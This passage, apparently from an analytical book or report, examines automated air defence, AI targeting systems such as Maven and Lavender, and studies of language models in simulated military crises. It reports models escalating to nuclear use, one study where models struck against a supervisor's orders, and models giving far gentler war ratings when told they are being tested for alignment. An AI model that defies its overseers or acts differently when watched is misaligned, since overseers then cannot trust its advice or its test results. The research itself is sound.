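| Iran on Israel, June 2025 | Israel: about 86% of ballistic missiles stopped | Radar data suggested hits on five bases that Israel had not disclosed |
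| Iran on Al Udeid air base, Qatar, June 2025 | United States: 13 of 14 missiles stopped; Qatar: 18 of 19 | Satellite images showed damage to a communications dome |

The 99% figure for April 2024 looks much too high for ballistic missiles, the hardest targets. Iran fired roughly 120 of them. If half failed on their own and nine of the remaining 60 hit bases, the defences stopped at most 51 of 60, or 85%. The defences did very well against the slow drones, but American, Israeli and other pilots shot down many of those, so the result was not mainly due to automatic fire.

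The 2026 war has left a longer public record of attacks that got through air defences. The Congressional Research Service lists press reports of an attack that damaged five tanker aircraft on the ground in Saudi Arabia in March, and of another in Jordan in September that lightly damaged eight F-15s and severely damaged an A-10. The list can show that defences failed, but not how often they succeeded.

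### Why saturation defeats individual approval

A saturation attack sends more weapons at once than the defender can deal with one by one. How soon it overwhelms people depends mainly on how late the weapons come into view. A missile skimming the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is close. The usual approximation for the distance at which a radar can first detect it, in kilometres, with both heights in metres, is:

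distance ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

A radar antenna 16 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 4 metres from about 25 km away. At 290 metres per second, the missile covers that distance in 85 seconds. An officer who has to approve each shot would have 8.5 seconds per missile if ten arrived together, and less than 3 seconds each for thirty. The actual time is shorter, because the computer needs time to establish a track and the interceptor needs time to fly.

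More officers would help only up to a point, since they would have to agree on who takes which missile. The practical solution is to approve a whole group of targets in advance by letting the system fire at anything in a given sector that moves like a missile, which is automatic mode even if the orders use another name. People still decide when to switch it on and off, which directions it covers and what counts as a missile.

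Slow drones give defenders more time. A drone flying at 185 km/h takes over five hours to cover 1,000 km, and even if radar first detects it 30 km away, the defenders have almost ten minutes. Saturation is therefore a good argument for automatic fire against ballistic and sea-skimming missiles, but a weak argument for it against a few drones. But attackers use drones and missiles together. The Gettysburg was dealing with drones, cruise missiles and returning jets on the same night, and a rule that allows automatic fire only at fast missiles does not protect a jet misidentified as one.

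Even a good defence will also usually let through part of a large attack. If it has a 95% chance of stopping each missile, independently of the others, it will let through an average of 5 out of 100 and has a 0.6% chance of stopping them all. If each interceptor hits 78% of the time, the defence has to fire two at every missile to reach 95%. Defense Daily describes a "punishing rate" of interceptor use in 2026. A defender running short of interceptors has to let some weapons through, and when dozens arrive together, a computer has to work out which ones will do the least harm where they land.

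### Why nobody can compare the error rates

An air defence system's reported success rate depends on which missiles are counted. If an enemy fires 100 missiles, of which 40 break up or fly wide and 20 are heading for empty ground, and the defences stop 34 of the other 40, the rate could accurately be reported as 34% of all missiles fired, about 57% of those that did not break up or fly wide, or 85% of the 40 that remained a threat.

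| What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Missiles that did no harm, out of all launched | 94% |
| Threatening missiles that the defences stopped | 85% |
| Missiles that the defences stopped, out of all launched | 34% |

Governments rarely say which of these they mean. They also have reason to hide where missiles land, because an accurate list of impacts would help the enemy aim.

Even the number of friendly-fire errors is uncertain. In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an American drone over the Red Sea, and both failed. Germany disclosed the mistake, but a navy could easily keep quiet about a shot that hit nothing. No armed force publishes how many friendly aircraft it correctly left alone. Valduga notes that friendly fire caused three of the four F-15E losses in the war with Iran, but that figure, like the 1991 figure for American tanks and Bradleys,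 is a share of losses rather than an error rate.

The published interception figures also do not separate the shots that a computer fired in automatic mode from those that a person approved, so they cannot be used to determine which performs better. Even with separate figures, a raw comparison would be misleading, because crews switch to automatic mode when attacks are heaviest.

Armed forces could calculate much of this themselves from recordings like the Vincennes' data tapes. But an enemy could also learn how to fly past a system from a table of the tracks it most often gets wrong.

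## AI that selects targets, 2017–2026

Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot select targets using rules that engineers wrote, so an investigator can read a rule and find the mistake in it. For example, the RAF found after the Tornado shootdown that Patriot's description of an anti-radiation missile was too broad. In 2017 the United States began to field software that derives its own criteria from examples, and Israel and Ukraine now use such software too. Most of it is decision support, which recommends targets and leaves a person to decide whether to attack.

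### How software learns to recognise a tank

To build an image recogniser, people first label thousands of pictures, marking every tank, lorry and person. A neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, then produces a label for each picture. A training procedure compares that label with the correct one and shifts each value slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the network can label new pictures, as long as they resemble the ones it was trained on. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of a 2026 book on the American programme, says one algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images.

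Programmers do not give the network a definition of a tank, so its output may depend on the turret and tracks, or on the shadow that a tank casts on sand, and it is hard to tell which by reading the values. The review reports that the success rate of models fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The algorithms also had trouble with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off. Changes in scenery do not cause this problem for a Phalanx, which checks only how an object moves.

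More training examples help, but armies can't collect them at will, since Russian air-defence missiles are harder to photograph from every angle than pedestrians. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, who argues that a battlefield will always vary more than the data used to build and test a system.

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a US Air Force general's account of an experimental target-recognition program. Engineers had given the program data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. When they switched to a sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above, the program was correct about 25% of the time, although its confidence was 90%.

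The mathematics helps to explain how confidence can be so wrong. Many recognisers give each category a score s and convert the scores into percentages:

confidence in one category = e^s for that category ÷ the sum of e^s over all categories

Suppose the scores are 5 for "tank", 2.5 for "lorry" and 1 for "bus". The formula gives 91%, 7% and 2%. The 91% means only that "tank" scored well above the other two. If the object is a combine harvester and the software has no category for one, the percentages still add up to 100 and one of the three labels still ranks highest. Engineers can adjust the percentages to match how often the labels are right on test pictures, but the adjustment holds only for similar pictures. Acting only on labels above 90% would therefore give an officer little protection against mistakes, just as the highest reliability rating on Petrov's console did not prove that an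 attack was under way.

### Soldiers and software on the same task

Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, began in April 2017 as an attempt to search drone video. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Maven, describes five people staring at drone feeds all day and still missing a lot. Google supplied early algorithms but did not renew its contract after its employees protested in 2018. The data company Palantir then built the Maven Smart System, a digital map that now takes in about 179 data feeds and can pass an approved target to a unit that will fire on it.

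The earliest accuracy figures appear to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a press report that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy after a week of trials in the Middle East. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that special forces in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. It later helped them somewhat, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

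Both could be true, even of the same software. Suppose a video shows 100 people, and the software marks 80 of them but also marks 100 bushes as people. Its recall, the share of people it found, is 80%. Its precision is only 44%, because just 80 of its 180 marks are people. "Accuracy" in a press report could refer to either measure.

The best-known comparison with humans dates from 2024. According to Bloomberg figures relayed by the news site Nordot, soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven could do so about 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow. The corps developed the system through a series of exercises.

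These figures support the view that people were better at recognising tanks, but they leave out most of what a fair test needs, including the soldiers' score in snow, which presumably fell too, and how long the soldiers and Maven each took. They also omit false alarms, so a unit can't use them to work out how many of the objects Maven identified as tanks really were tanks.

The software has also changed since then. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown's CSET, describes a 90-day cycle in which soldiers test the system and developers revise it. In one case, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, and the developers improved it. No newer comparison on the same images appears to be public.

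An army can still have good reason to use a recogniser that is less accurate than its analysts, because it never has enough analysts. Suppose satellite images show 1,000 tanks, and the analysts have time to look at only a fifth of the images, which show 200 of them. If the analysts recognise 84% of the tanks they see, they find 168. Software that scans every image finds 600 if it recognises 60%, and 300 even if it recognises only 30%. Kraus writes that during one American raid an algorithm detected somebody hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

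That argument holds if people then check what the software found. This is a sensible way to divide the work, because they would check one small patch of an image instead of the whole archive. But it wouldn't save them any work if the software wrongly marked too many bushes, and they wouldn't catch its mistakes if they approved the marks without looking.

### A thousand decisions an hour

The first trials used easy targets. In 2020, at Fort Liberty in North Carolina, a program picked out a target in satellite images, soldiers confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The target was a decommissioned tank, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes an experiment in late 2020 with an inflatable tank in the open.

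Probasco reports that in later exercises, a team of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had over 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American history. But the 2003 cell was working in a real war, and the comparison concerns efficiency. It does not show that the smaller team picked the wrong target less often.

Army leaders hope that such units will make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to leave a target alone. If 20 people shared that work equally and each decided alone, they would each have 72 seconds per decision.

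The war in Ukraine tested the corps. Manson says the algorithms were not very good in February 2022 because nobody had adapted them to Ukraine or to the snow and the tanks there. The Americans gathered more satellite images, had companies retrain the software overnight, and used the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv as training data. By May they were frequently passing what they called "points of interest" to the Ukrainians. Kraus puts the number at 70 on some days, with a record of 267.

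Language models then sped up the work around the images. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, puts the system's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before they were introduced and 5,000 afterwards, or one every 17 seconds around the clock. Manson warns that the process has become so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding. One officer told her how he had agreed with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." His words alone do not show whether this was automation bias or the algorithm was right each time.

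Supporters of Maven point out that people make terrible mistakes without it. During the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. A member of the Maven team claimed that the ten would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. That may be true, but nobody can test it. Another member, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". That is wrong as a general statement, because on the 2024 figures the machine was worse than people at recognising tanks.

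### Lavender and the Gospel

Israeli intelligence officers say a program called Lavender used phone records and other data to decide whether men in Gaza belonged to an armed group. This is much harder than finding a tank in a picture, where someone can check the answer.

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (April 2024) describes a program that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants (summarised in Fortune, 2024). People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list had as many as 37,000 names. A second program, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures. Longreads (2024) quotes a source who called officers a "rubber stamp" that spent about 20 seconds on each target.

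The Israeli military disputes much of this. Its replies went to several news organisations, and The Conversation quotes the one about independent checks.

| Question | Officers who spoke to +972 | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | A program that scores people as likely militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence; it denies using AI to identify terrorists |
| What is the list? | Up to 37,000 suspects, marked for possible air strikes | Not a list of people whom it may attack |
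| How did officers check a name? | For about 20 seconds, mostly to confirm that the target was a man | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| How many civilians could a strike kill? | Often 5 to 20 for one suspected militant | It assesses every strike to limit harm to civilians |

Some of these statements are compatible, because the military's reply describes a rule and the officers describe what they say they did. A rule can require an independent examination while tired officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on each name.

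The officers had direct knowledge but spoke anonymously, and Fortune could not verify their account. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military AI, notes that what outsiders know about Lavender comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli analysts. Many outlets covered the story, but most repeated one investigation, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Middle East Eye had separately reported an Israeli intelligence source as saying that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", which supports the claim about hasty checks. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully judge the reports without access to the systems, but that the evidence suggests AI was used more for speed than for accuracy.

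The officers also said they knew that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. As a precision, that figure has a simple meaning:

1,000 nominations × 10% = 100 people who do not belong on the list

At the same rate, a list of 37,000 would contain 3,700 wrong nominations. The number of people killed by mistake could be lower or higher, depending on which strikes went ahead and who else was in the building.

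The figure could not have meant that the program was right about 90% of the people it scored. Suppose, for illustration, that it scored a million people, of whom 30,000 were militants, and classified 90% of each group correctly. It would have listed 27,000 militants and 97,000 other people, so only 22% of the names would have been right. The list would also have been over three times as long as the one the officers described.

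The 90% accuracy figure depends on who counted as a militant. +972 Magazine writes that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases by the program's own lax criteria. According to Fortune, the data behind the program included some civil defence workers. If engineers used them as examples of militants, the program would have learned to score similar people highly, and a check against the same labels would have counted those people as correctly identified.

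Checking whether the target was male could have caught few of these errors. If 10 of the 100 people wrongly listed were women, the check would have removed them and left 90 wrongly listed men among 990 names, raising precision from 90% to about 91%.

The officers probably also had time for a better check. Ten minutes on each of 37,000 names comes to about 6,200 hours, or a month's work for 26 officers on eight-hour days. Ten minutes is still too short for a proper investigation, but it is 30 times as long as the officers say they spent on each name.

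The software caused only part of the harm the officers describe. If commanders really allowed at least five civilian deaths for each suspected militant, 1,000 strikes could have killed 5,000 civilians within that limit, even if every target had been a militant. People set that limit, and a more accurate program would not have changed it.

### Drones that finish the attack on their own

In Ukraine, the most common use of AI in a weapon is automatic terminal guidance, which steers a small attack drone to a target the pilot has chosen. The pilot flies the drone by its video picture, but the radio link often fails in the last stretch, when the drone is close to a Russian jammer or drops behind trees. The pilot therefore marks the target on the screen while the link still works, and the software tracks that part of the image and steers towards it until impact.

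The usually quoted hit rates come from Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. She estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised drones' success rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%, so an attacker would need one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. Neither army seems to have published a trial that would confirm her estimate.

The estimate also needs a clear denominator. If jamming or gunfire stops half the drones before the pilot can mark a target, even software that never misses can't raise the hit rate above 50% of all launches. A rate of 70–80% is more plausible if it counts only drones that get close enough to lock on.

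Nordot also describes Ukrainian long-range drones with an onboard computer that stores satellite and terrain data. According to an unnamed source, they can hit within metres of the aim point despite jamming. Planners choose the target and the route in advance. In both kinds of drone, the software replaces a radio or satellite signal. It outperforms a pilot who can no longer see the target, so the hit rates are not evidence that it chooses targets better than a person does.

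Having a drone choose its own target is harder. Manson says automatic target recognition has not succeeded on the drones the Pentagon is developing. Engineers trained Maven's algorithms on images of Chinese ships, and the software could sometimes recognise a destroyer. But fitting it to many types of drone proved difficult, and the algorithms arrived late. She also reports a test in which a boat under tow switched itself into autonomous mode, capsized the boat towing it and headed towards the captain in the water.

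Some American planners think that weak target recognition could be good enough at sea. They imagine declaring an area of ocean a war zone, giving merchant ships time to leave, and treating whatever remains as hostile. With fewer civilian ships in the area, a larger share of the objects that a recogniser labelled as military would be military, even if it correctly labelled only 60% of military objects and mislabelled 10% of civilian ones.

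| Place | Military objects | Civilian objects | Correctly labelled military | Wrongly labelled military | Labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared area of sea | 90 | 10 | 54 | 1 | 98% |
| City | 10 | 990 | 6 | 99 | 6% |

The software is equally good in both rows. The plan depends on the ships having actually left, and a crew that misses the warning is in the same position as the pilots of Iran Air flight 655. Manson points out that American ships may also be in the area. The recogniser would have to tell them apart from enemy ships.

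### What is known about AI in the war with Iran

American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran that began in February 2026, and 7,800 by late March, according to Manson. The White House counted over 13,000 in the first 38 days. Manson has reported that the military used Maven alongside Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. She says the language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision, but do not pick out targets in images. The head of Central Command has confirmed the use of AI tools and said they cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. His command says people make the final decisions.

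None of this shows how many targets the software found, because armed forces keep lists of air bases and headquarters for years before a war, though Manson expects that many of the targets in Iran were moving. The number of strikes also does not measure success. Bateman, who once advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, compares such totals to the body counts of earlier wars, and says he is not sure how the military is using AI in Iran.

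The worst known mistake was a strike on a school in Minab that killed about 170 people, most of them children. Investigators have been examining whether AI was involved, but no published inquiry appears to have blamed it. An out-of-date entry in a target list could lead to such a strike whether a person or a program retrieved it, so the result alone does not show the cause.

There is better evidence of error in intelligence reports written with AI. CNN reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that a US Special Operations Command intelligence report, written partly with AI, had wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air for an operation to stop the ship when somebody checked other evidence and found that the report was false. Officers at NORAD had caught an error the same way in 1979.

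### "Appropriate" human judgement

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", still applies unless the update that the White House ordered has replaced it. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. They need not review supervised systems, such as the Phalanx, that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks.

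Maven does not count as an autonomous weapon under the directive, because a person has to approve each attack. An officer who approves a target every few seconds without looking would still satisfy the directive on paper. Lieutenant General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps, readily agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system, and said "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

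In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic also disagreed over the word "appropriate". The company was willing to support targeting, but refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. By Manson's account, chief executive Dario Amodei thought language models were not ready for such weapons and needed more testing. Administration officials called the company left-wing, and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google. Google had promised in 2018 not to use AI for weapons, but dropped that promise less than seven years later.

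A company can agree to supply a model without claiming that the model is fit to choose whom to attack. The Pentagon is nevertheless offering $100 million in a competition for AI companies to build drone swarms that obey spoken orders. Amodei says he objects because the models are not yet reliable enough, so good enough test results could remove his objection. By contrast, many of the Google employees who protested in 2018 objected to working on war at all.

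## Language models in simulated crises, 2024–2026

Language models learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and general-purpose models were not built to fight wars. Since 2024 researchers have put them into simulated crises as leaders or advisers and recorded how far they escalated. The results also bear on a supposed strength of machines, that they give the same answer to the same case. The statistical rules that outperformed experts in Meehl's comparisons do this, but language models are much less consistent.

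### Early games and a comparison with experts

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in games where one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. The games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. Each day, every country could exchange messages and take up to three other actions, and a second model then described the consequences. The full list of 27 actions ranged from trade agreements to a nuclear strike. All five models showed some escalation, often sudden and hard to predict, and most escalated even when the game began without conflict. The countries tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons.

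Newer models behaved similarly in a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that the study covered 12 models and that models launched simulated nuclear strikes even against a supervisor's orders.

Rivera's game had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have escalated less. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence or academia and divided them into 48 teams. In their game, Chinese militia boats gather around an American carrier group near Taiwan, and the players recommend when a new AI weapon may fire. The weapon then misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the players plan what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played 80 simulated games in each set-up.

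GPT-3.5 did not differ statistically significantly from the experts in how often it chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of GPT-4 for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9. The models were more cautious than the experts in some ways and more aggressive in others. All three were more likely to favour holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. The game has no best answer, so agreement with the experts does not show that a model chose well.

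The models were insensitive to some facts that should have mattered. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the simulated teams did. But when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. (The first priority was to protect American lives, which might explain part of this.)

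### Nuclear games between newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two opposing nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

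At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached each level. A game that a model played against itself counts as two appearances.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
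| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2's 14% is misleading because both of its all-out wars were accidents. In Payne's simulation, a nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of being accidentally replaced by one up to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Gemini started its one all-out war deliberately. The table evidently counts accidental actions as well as chosen ones, so accidents may have inflated the other columns too.

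The rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had taken the more extreme action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Eight of the options were concessions, and no model ever chose one. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, but it is less puzzling if the models were playing to win, since a concession would usually have lost them territory.

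His most interesting result concerns deadlines. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against the other models when there was no deadline, and won six of eight when there was one. The win record alone is fairly weak evidence. If deadlines made no difference, six wins scattered at random over 12 games would all land in the eight deadline games about 3% of the time:

28 ÷ 924 ≈ 0.03

There are 28 ways to choose six games out of eight, and 924 ways to choose six out of twelve. The escalation levels are more convincing. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 never went beyond the first level of tactical nuclear use, and with one it always reached at least that level. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without, such as a regime fighting for survival, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Running each scenario both with and without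 a deadline would separate them.

### Strikes on civilians

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted Rivera's game to test which targets models would attack. In each game, one model controlled six countries for 14 turns, with three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. Five of the listed actions were strikes on targets that Drinkall treats as purely civilian, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Another five were strikes on dual-use targets, such as ports and power stations, that can be lawful to attack. Each model played the game 30 times.

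| Model | Games with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per game | Dual-use strikes per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.9 | 14.8 |

Six countries can take up to 252 actions in a game, so even Llama targeted civilians in only about 1.4% of actions. Picking actions at random from the list would have produced 42 civilian strikes per game, so the models were avoiding these targets most of the time. That is not good enough for an adviser on targeting, because an officer should never propose bombing a refugee camp.

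Expected civilian casualties per strike on a civilian or dual-use target also rose as the games went on, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test with a single question would have missed this increase. Drinkall based the casualty values on three past attacks for each type of target, so they are better for comparing strikes than for predicting deaths.

The experiment varied the wording only by setting the crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. The region had no significant effect on civilian strikes, though with only ten games per model in each region, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. However, Gemini hit dual-use targets 1.8 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea.

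### The same question, asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of consistency. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, and the researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the deciding country and adding sentences. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

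In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. ERNIE chose a nuclear option least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23%. Both are Chinese models. Nearly all of the models' nuclear choices were threats. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude never did.

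All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. This sounds worse than it is. A model that gives its favourite answer 85% of the time will give it five times in a row only about 44% of the time:

0.85^5 ≈ 0.44

More worryingly, on 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same question could get conflicting advice about whether to choose a nuclear option, and neither would know unless they compared answers.

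The disagreement comes from the way a language model produces text. It scores each possible next word, converts the scores into probabilities as many image recognisers do, and then draws a word at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. If the choice came down to two answers with scores a and b, the first would appear with probability

e^(a/T) ÷ (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T))

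Suppose "hold fire" scores 2 and "fire" scores 1.5, and a new wording of the same facts raises "fire" to 2.5.

| Temperature | "Hold fire", original wording | "Hold fire", new wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 1% |

At the lower temperature the model looks almost perfectly consistent, because it repeats whichever answer has the higher score. That does not make the answer any better. If the scores favour the wrong answer, the model will give the wrong answer 99 times in 100. A low temperature also turns a modest shift caused by wording into a complete reversal. (Real models usually write many words before they commit to an answer, and one different word early on can lead the rest of the reasoning elsewhere.)

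Asking a model the same question repeatedly measures only how random its answers are. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, with all five answers agreeing on 72% of prompts, compared with 25% for DeepSeek. But Gemini also chose nuclear use more often than any other model.

On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this variation may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines and Pakistan's includes a threat of early use. Jensen and colleagues therefore do not call the differences a bias. Telling the models that the state's survival was at risk and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

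Those sentences added information, so a careful human adviser might have changed their answer too. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) used a stricter test that kept the facts the same, with five models that answered in their own words. Rewording the prompt changed the models' recommendations, and so did running the same prompt again. The differences went far beyond vocabulary or sentence structure. The models were more consistent when they had to respond to one specific incident, probably because fewer responses made sense.

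In the preprint *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) found something similar when AI refereed the game instead of playing it. The referees, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruled twice on 378 moves, with the same dice rolls each time. The second ruling changed 3–6% of outcomes when they could only adjust a difficulty taken from a rulebook, and 14–16% when they set the difficulty themselves. Starting from a fixed rule made their rulings more consistent, but Epstein did not measure whether they were right.

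### One sentence about being tested

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The prompt told the model that it led a country and was considering a full-scale war to make another government change its policy. It gave five forecasts, each either low or high: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. The model then rated its willingness to start the war from 0 to 100. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" at the start of the prompt and ten times without it, for a total of 12,800 ratings.

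The sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, a fall of 13.4 points (95% confidence interval 10.7 to 16.2). The rating fell for all 20 models. It fell least for Gemini 3.5 Flash, by 5.4 points, and most for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 26.8 to almost zero.

The extra sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of success had the largest effect on the rating for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 once it was added. This was mainly because success and domestic support counted for less. After adjusting for the lower scores, Chupilkin found no significant increase in the weight the models gave to civilian deaths.

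The experiment does not show that models deceive their examiners. A model could read the sentence as an instruction to apply human values, and a person who read it might also reconsider starting a war. The experiment did not test a neutral extra sentence for comparison, and Chupilkin cannot say whether "tested", "alignment" or "human values" made the difference. But the cause hardly matters to someone buying a military adviser, because a system that is told it is being tested may give much more peaceful advice than it gives later.

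### No stakes, few people and a menu of attacks

GPT-5.2 appears in two of these studies and looks far more dangerous in one than in the other. It used nuclear weapons in 64% of its appearances in Payne's games but in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen's escalation questions. Part of the gap is arithmetic, because a game offers many chances. At 2% per turn, a side would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games:

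1 − 0.98^16 ≈ 0.28

The rest probably comes from the game's rules, opponents and accidents. A rate of nuclear use therefore describes how a model behaved in a particular game, and can't be assumed to hold in a real crisis.

The options offered to the models can also affect their choices. Half of Drinkall's 30 options were military strikes, which he accepts may have encouraged aggression. Four of Jensen's five escalation options involved threats or force. Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of their fixed list by adding "None of the above" to a sample of prompts. The models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. Across all types of question, only one of the 40 alternatives the models proposed had a nuclear element. Jensen's list left out some conditional and mixed answers, but it does not seem to have hidden a large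 preference for peaceful ones.

Like people in a wargame, models in these simulations also face neither death nor even the reprimand that Petrov received. Rivera and colleagues tried to make the stakes seem real by telling the models that their actions would have real-world consequences. It is hard to know whether that worked, or whether models escalate more or less in these games than they would in use. A model that treats the crisis as a game may escalate to win, while one that treats it as a safety test may show more restraint than it otherwise would.

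The biggest gap in this research is the lack of human comparisons. Of the studies described here, only Lamparth's put human experts through the same game as the models, and those models are now several generations old. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use in his games remarkably high by historical standards, but no real crisis has awarded points for escalating. A better comparison would be officers playing his game under the same rules. They might also use nuclear weapons in most games, though there is some reason to doubt it. Lamparth and colleagues cite a history of American wargaming in which replacing human players with early computer models led to more nuclear use. Experts would also have to answer the same questions several times to show whether a model that gives consistent answers to 43% of escalation prompts is less consistent than a tired officer.

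### Who decides on a launch

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had said in some form as of August 2026 that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea had not, and most of the models recommended nuclear options more often for North Korea than for any other country.

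It would be hard to check whether a state keeps such a promise. Fujimoto and Benz note that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors measured the neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. No comparable measurement can show what an AI system will do, let alone how much a president relied on it. Even arms control that inspectors can verify has weakened. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

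The promises are also about who makes the decision, and a model can influence that decision without making it. It might summarise the intelligence, estimate the enemy's intentions or draft the options. The Soviet Union could have made the same promise about Perimeter. Its bunker crew had the final decision, but they had little except their instruments to base it on.
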